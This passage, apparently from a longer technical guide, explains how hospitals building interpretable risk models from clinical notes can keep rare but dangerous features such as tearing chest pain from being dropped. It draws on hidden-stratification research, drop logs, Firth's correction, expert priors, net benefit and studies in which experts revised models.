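Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem called *hidden stratification*, where a model does well on a broad category but badly on an unlabelled subgroup. If a frequency threshold removed "tearing pain" but kept "chest pain", patients with a torn aorta could become such a subgroup. The hospital might not notice, because "tearing pain" has little effect on AUC.

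Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found several examples. One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures on x-rays but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, a type identified when a radiologist later labelled each fracture. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 fractures but more than half of the roughly 12 that the model missed.

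A second model was trained to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest x-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. With a feature bottleneck, a doctor might have noticed a large weight on "chest drain visible".

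Rarity alone doesn't explain these failures. The detection rate for the rarest fracture location was 95.7%, not significantly below the overall rate, although its 29 cases are too few to rule out a real difference. On x-rays of limbs and joints, the model had an AUC of 0.98 for metal hardware, which appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43%. Hardware is easy to see, while degenerative disease is subtle and was often missing from the original labels.

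Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden subgroups. Experts can list them in advance, but they may forget some. They can also examine the model's errors, though a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to show a pattern. The third way is to have a program group similar images and then compare the groups' error rates. On the pneumothorax cases, this separated a high-error group in which 17% of cases had drains from a low-error group in which 84% did. It didn't separate the limb x-rays usefully.

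Later methods build on automatic grouping. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) finds possible subgroups by clustering a trained network's internal representations. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) looks for subgroups when hospital records lack the information to define them, and warns that failures don't always match the categories developers have recorded.

Automatic grouping can also have a frequency threshold. Oakden-Rayner's team considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so the 81 cervical fractures and the 29 in the rarest location were each too few to form one.

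## Keeping rare features that experts consider important

Thresholds, kappa cut-offs and L1 penalties can each remove the tearing-pain feature, so the hospital has to protect it at every step. In one procedure, doctors list the features that must be kept, the program logs every feature it drops, doctors review the rare ones in that log, and the team decides how to handle each. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, so the evidence for the whole procedure is indirect.

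### Asking experts before counting

Doctors should write the *must-keep list* before they see any frequencies or fitted weights, because a finished model can influence their judgement. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed the model. They tended to construct explanations for its patterns without clear evidence, and they relied on the model more when a pattern was harder to interpret.

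Fitted weights are a poor substitute for an expert's list of important features. The radiologist who worked with McInerney and colleagues judged in advance which features were relevant to each of 12 report categories. The model ranked a relevant feature first in only five categories. Ranking the features by weight separated relevant from irrelevant ones with an average AUC of 0.67.

Each entry needs a definition, what staff should do when the feature is present, and a rough range for its effect on the odds of a bad outcome. Several doctors should write their lists separately. If each doctor has a 70% chance of remembering tearing pain, one doctor will omit it 30% of the time, but three doctors working independently will all omit it less than 3% of the time.

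### Logging what the program drops

The *drop log* records each removed feature, the number of notes that contain it, how many of the patients described in those notes had a bad outcome, and the rule that removed it. It should also include must-keep features that the language model never proposed or that appear in no notes.

| Feature | Notes | Bad outcomes | Removed by | Must-keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
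| Sudden tearing chest or back pain | 30 | 18 | Minimum share of 1% | Yes |
| Severe drug allergy | 30 | 2 | Minimum share of 1% | Yes |
| Catheter from one particular batch | 3 | 2 | Minimum count of four | No |
| Note ends with a blank line | 3 | 2 | Minimum count of four | No |

The last two features have identical counts, but a doctor would investigate the catheters and ignore the blank lines.

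Outcome rates can also mislead. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) recalls a well-known model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than those without it. Doctors had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A reviewer who looked only at death rates might have concluded that asthma was harmless.

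*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) provides a partial precedent for the log. Mu and Chen have a language model identify autoencoder units that respond to artifacts, such as note templates, and suppress those units during training. They keep a record of the suppressed units, so a doctor can check whether any represented a real symptom.

Hegselmann's reviewers had no such record. A program had already cut 1,423 features to 80, and the researchers warn that it may have removed important confounders before the reviewers could notice them. The program ranked features by their average contribution to the log-odds, one of the measures that rank the medicines feature above tearing pain.

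The review took about three minutes per item. At that rate, reviewing a log of 200 features would take ten hours, so reviewers should start with the must-keep features and those with unusually high outcome rates.

### How uncertain a rare feature's weight is

The right treatment depends partly on how precisely the data can determine the feature's weight. For a single yes/no feature, the weight is the logarithm of the *odds ratio*, the number by which the feature multiplies the odds of a bad outcome. Its standard error is approximately

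SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the numbers of bad and good outcomes among notes with the feature, and c and d are the same numbers among notes without it. For tearing pain, this is √(1/18 + 1/12 + 1/482 + 1/9,488), or about 0.38. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the weight.

| Notes with the feature | Bad outcomes | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
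| 30 | 18 | 30 | 14 to 62 |
| 3 | 2 | 38 | 3.5 to 420 |
| 3 | 3 | Infinite | The formula fails |

The 9,970 notes without tearing pain contribute almost nothing to its standard error, so adding more of them would hardly help. Yan and Bien (2018), in *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions*, prove a similar result for ordinary linear regression. If a feature occurs in k inputs, the chance that its estimated weight is wrong by more than η is at least

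2Φ(−η√k / s)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The total number of inputs does not appear in the formula. With k = 3, the chance of an error larger than s is at least 8%, however much other data there is. With k = 30, the bound is below one in ten million.

The infinite estimate is an example of *separation*, where the features perfectly separate some or all of the bad outcomes from the good ones. Suppose the true risk of a bad outcome is 60% for patients whose notes contain a feature, but only three notes contain it. There is a 22% chance that all three patients have a bad outcome, which makes the estimated odds ratio infinite, and a 6% chance that none do, which makes it zero.

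### Firth's correction

*Firth's correction* gives a finite estimate even when there is separation. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood ℓ(θ), the fitting procedure maximises

ℓ(θ) + ½ log |I(θ)|

where |I(θ)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the data reveal about the weights. With one yes/no feature, this is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each of the four counts, as Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) explain in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*.

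The correction barely changes the odds ratio for tearing pain, from 30 to 29. It lowers the odds ratio from 38 to 32 when two of three notes have bad outcomes, and replaces infinity with 134 when all three do. That last estimate is still nearly useless, because its 95% interval runs from about 13 to 18,000. The interval comes from the *profile likelihood*, which measures how well each possible odds ratio fits the data. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* recommends this method over the standard-error formula when data are sparse, and warns that Firth estimates can be implausible even though they are finite.

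Firth's correction also pulls predicted risks towards 50%, which makes them too high when bad outcomes are rare. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, one of five patients with a risk factor had a bad outcome, and so did five of the 100 without it. The correction raised the average predicted risk from 5.7% to 6.4%. Refitting only the intercept brings the average back to 5.7% and leaves the other weights unchanged. The invented hospital has 500 bad outcomes, so with 20 features the average would rise only from 5.0% to about 5.1%.

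### Using the experts' estimates

The ranges on the must-keep list can provide more information than Firth's correction. Suppose the doctors are 95% sure that tearing pain multiplies the odds by between 5 and 100. On the log scale, this is roughly a normal distribution with mean m = 3.11 and standard deviation τ = 0.76. Combining it with an estimated weight b gives

(m/τ² + b/SE²) / (1/τ² + 1/SE²)

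This is a weighted average in which the more precise source gets more weight.

| Data | Odds ratio from the data alone | Combined with the doctors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 bad outcomes in 30 notes | 30 (14 to 62) | 28 (14 to 54) |
| 2 bad outcomes in 3 notes | 38 (3.5 to 420) | 26 (7 to 93) |

The doctors' estimate makes little difference when there are 30 notes, but it supplies most of the information when there are only three. Anyone reading the model should know that the weight is then mainly a medical opinion.

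### Lower thresholds for named features

Thirty notes are enough to estimate a useful weight for tearing pain, so the simplest way to keep the feature is to lower its threshold. Liu, Hsu and Ma's method of multiple minimum supports sets each item's threshold partly by its frequency. The hospital could instead set thresholds by the must-keep list, requiring ten confirmed notes for a listed feature and 100 for any other.

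The predictor needs a matching exception. Under the unscaled L1 penalty of 30 from the earlier example, tearing pain would still get a weight of zero. Halving that penalty for must-keep features would be just enough to give it a nonzero weight. Each must-keep feature takes up a place on the list, and someone has to check its values.

There is some evidence that discarding rare features reduces accuracy. Yan and Bien predicted hotel ratings from the adjectives in TripAdvisor reviews. With about 170,000 training reviews, an L1-penalised regression had a mean squared error of 0.731 using all the adjectives and 0.765 using only the common ones.

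Removing only very rare features may do little harm to predictions. In *Tree-Guided Rare Feature Selection and Logic Aggregation with Electronic Health Records Data*, Chen, Aseltine and colleagues (2022) used 356 psychiatric diagnosis codes to predict suicide attempts. Removing codes found in fewer than 0.04% of 13,398 records, or about five records, left 173 codes and the AUC unchanged at 0.729. The share of suicide attempts among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk fell only from 22.7% to 22.5%.

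### Merging features under a broader one

A feature found in only three notes may need to share a weight with similar features. Suppose ten rare signs of the same danger each occur in three notes, with no overlap, and two of the three notes for each sign have bad outcomes. Each sign alone has an odds ratio of 38, with an interval from 3.5 to 420. The merged feature "any of these signs" has 30 notes and 20 bad outcomes, and its odds ratio is 40, with a narrower interval from 18 to 85.

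Merging features that are too different hides the high risk associated with a rare one. Suppose 800 of the hospital's notes mention chest or back pain, including the 30 with tearing pain, and 64 of those 800 patients had a bad outcome. If "tearing pain" is merged into "chest or back pain", the predicted risk for a patient with tearing pain drops from 60% to 8%.

Yan and Bien let the data decide how much to merge. They start with a tree of related features and give each branch its own adjustment γ. A feature's weight is the sum of the adjustments along its path, for example

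θ(tearing pain) = γ(all symptoms) + γ(chest or back pain) + γ(tearing pain)

A penalty pushes the adjustments towards zero. If the last adjustment is zero for every kind of chest or back pain, they all have the same weight. Tearing pain keeps its own adjustment if it is clearly more dangerous.

With 1,700 training reviews, the rarest adjective that an ordinary L1 penalty selected was "filthy", which appeared in 0.47% of reviews. The tree method used 797 adjectives that each appeared in only one review. It gave "yelled", "screaming" and "blaring" the same small negative weight, for instance, while the ordinary penalty gave all three a weight of zero. The tree method's accuracy advantage mostly disappeared with more data. With all the training reviews, its error was 0.729, compared with 0.731 for the ordinary penalty.

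Yan and Bien add up the merged features, so two signs count twice as much as one. Chen and colleagues join yes/no features with "or", so a patient with several signs counts once:

x₁ or x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Their method merged 297 of the 356 diagnosis codes into 41 broader features and left 59 separate. Merging all the codes would have hidden differences in risk. For example, severe depression in bipolar disorder had an odds ratio of 2.16 for a suicide attempt, while bipolar disorder in remission had one of 1.04. These methods need a sensible tree. Medicine already has one for diagnoses, but someone has to build one for features written by a language model.

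### Rules and referrals

Acting on some features is more useful than giving them a weight in the model. The severe drug allergy doesn't predict a bad outcome, but the hospital could add a rule that warns whoever prescribes the drug. This rule would work even if no past note mentioned the allergy.

Tearing pain could also have a rule, such as asking a senior doctor to see the patient whatever the predicted risk. If the extractor's flags were checked a second time, the rule would lead to about 37 referrals per 10,000 notes, 27 of them for patients who have the symptom. But the rule ignores everything else in the note, so a patient whose scan has already ruled out a torn aorta would still be referred unless the rule had an exception.

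Exceptions can also exclude patients who need help. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* reports that adding an expert's condition to a machine-learned alert rule raised the rule's precision but lowered its recall. The hospital should test each exception on past cases and count the patients who needed help but would have been excluded.

### Collecting more cases

The hospital could also look for more notes that mention tearing pain. With about 100 such notes, the 95% interval would extend a factor of 1.5 either side of the odds ratio, compared with 2.1 for the present 30. At a prevalence of 0.3%, finding 100 would require roughly 33,000 ordinary notes.

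Searching older notes for words such as "tearing" and "ripping" would be much faster. The weight remains valid if the hospital selects notes by symptom, regardless of outcome. Searching only among patients with a torn aorta would exaggerate the danger, because it would leave out patients who had the same pain and recovered quickly.

Older notes may also reflect different practices. Hegselmann's reviewers removed five patterns based on a blood-clotting test because the hospital had changed its measurement procedure. For the three catheters, more patients could be harmed while staff wait for more cases, so staff should inspect the batch immediately.

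### What a rare feature is worth

*Net benefit* measures whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than harm. If staff act when the predicted risk is at least t, it is

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)

A hospital that acts at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary actions for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts one ninth of a true positive. Flagging notes by tearing pain alone gives 18 true positives and 12 false positives per 10,000 notes, or a net of about 17 true positives (18 − 12/9).

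The medicines feature alone has no benefit at this level. Patients who take five or more medicines have a predicted risk of 6.5%, which is too low for staff to act. Acting on all 4,000 notes would give 260 − 3,740/9, a net loss of about 156.

| Staff act at a risk of | Medicines feature alone | Tearing pain alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 | 17 |
| 6% | 21 | 17 |
| 10% | 0 | 17 |
| 20% | 0 | 15 |

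The medicines feature is more useful only when the risk threshold at which staff act is below about 6.1%. Such a low threshold could be reasonable for something cheap, such as a phone call after discharge, but not for an urgent scan. The medicines feature ranks first by AUC either way, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

Extraction errors reduce the benefit. If staff acted on all 128 first-pass flags for tearing pain, the net benefit at a 10% risk would be about 10. The second check would raise it to about 14.

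These figures count every true positive as equally valuable, including cases where staff would have acted without the model. Doctors already know that tearing pain is dangerous, so the model helps only in cases they would have missed. Net benefit also depends on the chosen outcome. Acting on the drug allergy to prevent bad outcomes would have a slightly negative net benefit, but staff still need the warning about which drug to avoid.

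### What changed when experts edited models

Several teams have compared models before and after experts revised them. The table gives AUCs.

| Prediction | Change | Same hospital or unit | Another site or later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury after surgery | New types of feature and clearer definitions | 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Brain injury in children | Equal weight for two hospital campuses | 0.90 to 0.91 overall | 0.71 to 0.80 at the smaller campus |
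| Successful removal of a child's breathing tube | Penalties for rules that experts disputed | 0.817 to 0.814 | 0.791 to 0.799 |
| Return to intensive care | Removal of problematic patterns | 0.681 to 0.680 | Not compared |

The largest gain came when the clinical team noticed that a group of features was missing. In the kidney project, Feng and colleagues had at first told the language model to look only for patient characteristics, but the clinicians pointed out that the type of operation often affects the risk more. Adding surgical features raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70, and it rose further to 0.73 alongside more precise definitions. Each round of review took the team one to two hours.

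The same project shows why features on a must-keep list need a guaranteed place in the final model. The clinician suspected that the medicines patients took at home might matter, so the team told the language model to consider them. None of the ten features in the final model was a home medicine, because the program still chose features by how well they predicted the outcome.

Digitale's team asked 25 clinicians to judge 46 machine-learned rules, and the clinicians took a median of 20 minutes. For each rule, they estimated whether children who fit the rule were more or less likely than average to breathe successfully without the tube. The researchers then refitted the model with heavier penalties on rules where the clinicians' estimates differed from the data, or removed the rules with the largest differences. The gain at the second unit was statistically significant but small, and the table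 shows the best of several versions.

One rule shows how experts can correct a misleading count. None of the training examples it covered ended in successful removal of the tube, so it ranked as the worst sign in the data, but the clinicians rated it as one of the best. The success rate was 20% in later data from the same unit and 40% at the other unit. The clinicians may still have been too optimistic, but they were right to doubt a rate of zero.

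Removing rules can help too. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) started with 389 rules for warning intensive-care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing was about to fail. After expert review and retraining, 180 rules remained, and the F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.56. More than 70% of the alerts were correct, but the system caught only 1,045 of 2,529 events at an outside hospital. The researchers suggest the experts' caution may explain the low recall. Anyone removing rules for rare dangers should therefore check which cases the remaining rules miss.

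Hegselmann's reviewers removed 18 of 85 patterns. Five of the 18 combined two features, and removing these five accounted for most of the improvement over the full model, which had an AUC of 0.646. Removing the other 13 left AUC almost unchanged. The reviewers agreed to remove a pattern only if its problem affected many patients, so a serious error about a rare group could have stayed in the model.

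Features chosen by experts may also be easier to correct. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that, on skin-lesion images, correcting the values of clinicians' features raised accuracy, while correcting those of automatically generated features lowered it. In another test, an expert's corrections gave an accuracy of 88.6% and a language model's gave 83.9%. Using the expert's answers for just one feature, "has knees", raised the language model's result to 88.5%.

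None of these studies tested a must-keep list of rare features. A direct test would have experts write the list first, then compare models with and without it on the patients who have those features.

### When the experts are wrong

Expert estimates can do harm when data are scarce. Suppose the doctors give another feature the same range of 5 to 100, but it has no effect. If two of 30 patients with the feature have a bad outcome, the data alone give an odds ratio of 1.4. Combining the data with the doctors' estimate gives 5.2, with an interval from 1.8 to 15, which wrongly suggests a clear danger.

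The hospital can detect this conflict by comparing the two estimates before combining them. Here they differ by 2.6 standard errors, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the doctors' range were right. The team should then report both estimates and collect more cases. With only three notes, the comparison would rarely reveal the mistake.

Experts also disagree with each other. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that different reviewers would often make different decisions, partly because the criteria for removal were vague. Digitale's team gave more weight to a conflict between clinicians and the data when the clinicians agreed with each other. A more practical criterion for a must-keep list is whether a doctor can name the action that the feature should change. If doctors disagree about the action, a person can review the feature while they settle it.

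### Long lists, false alarms and coincidences

Adding 15 must-keep features to a list of 20 means the model takes longer to check, but it hardly affects individual explanations. If each added feature occurs in 0.3% of notes, notes contain only 0.045 of them on average. The hospital could show doctors the 20 common features and display a rare one only when it is present.

Alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose the hospital sees 10,000 patients a year and all 15 features are as rare and as hard to detect as tearing pain. Acting on first-pass flags would produce about 1,900 alerts a year, or five a day, and nearly four in five would be false. A second check would reduce this to about 560, or three every two days, and just over a quarter would be false. Staff are more likely to keep reading the second set. The hospital can also send less urgent alerts to a daily review and drop rules that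 never change what staff do.

Searching the drop log for features with high outcome rates will also turn up coincidences. As calculated earlier, a meaningless feature found in three notes has a 0.7% chance of looking dangerous, so a log with 500 such features would contain three or four that do. Doctors chose the 15 features on the must-keep list before seeing the outcomes, so even if all of them were equally rare and meaningless, only 0.1 would be expected to look dangerous by chance.

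The hospital should therefore treat a surprising feature from the log as a hypothesis and test it on next year's notes, unless the feature needs immediate action, as the catheters do.
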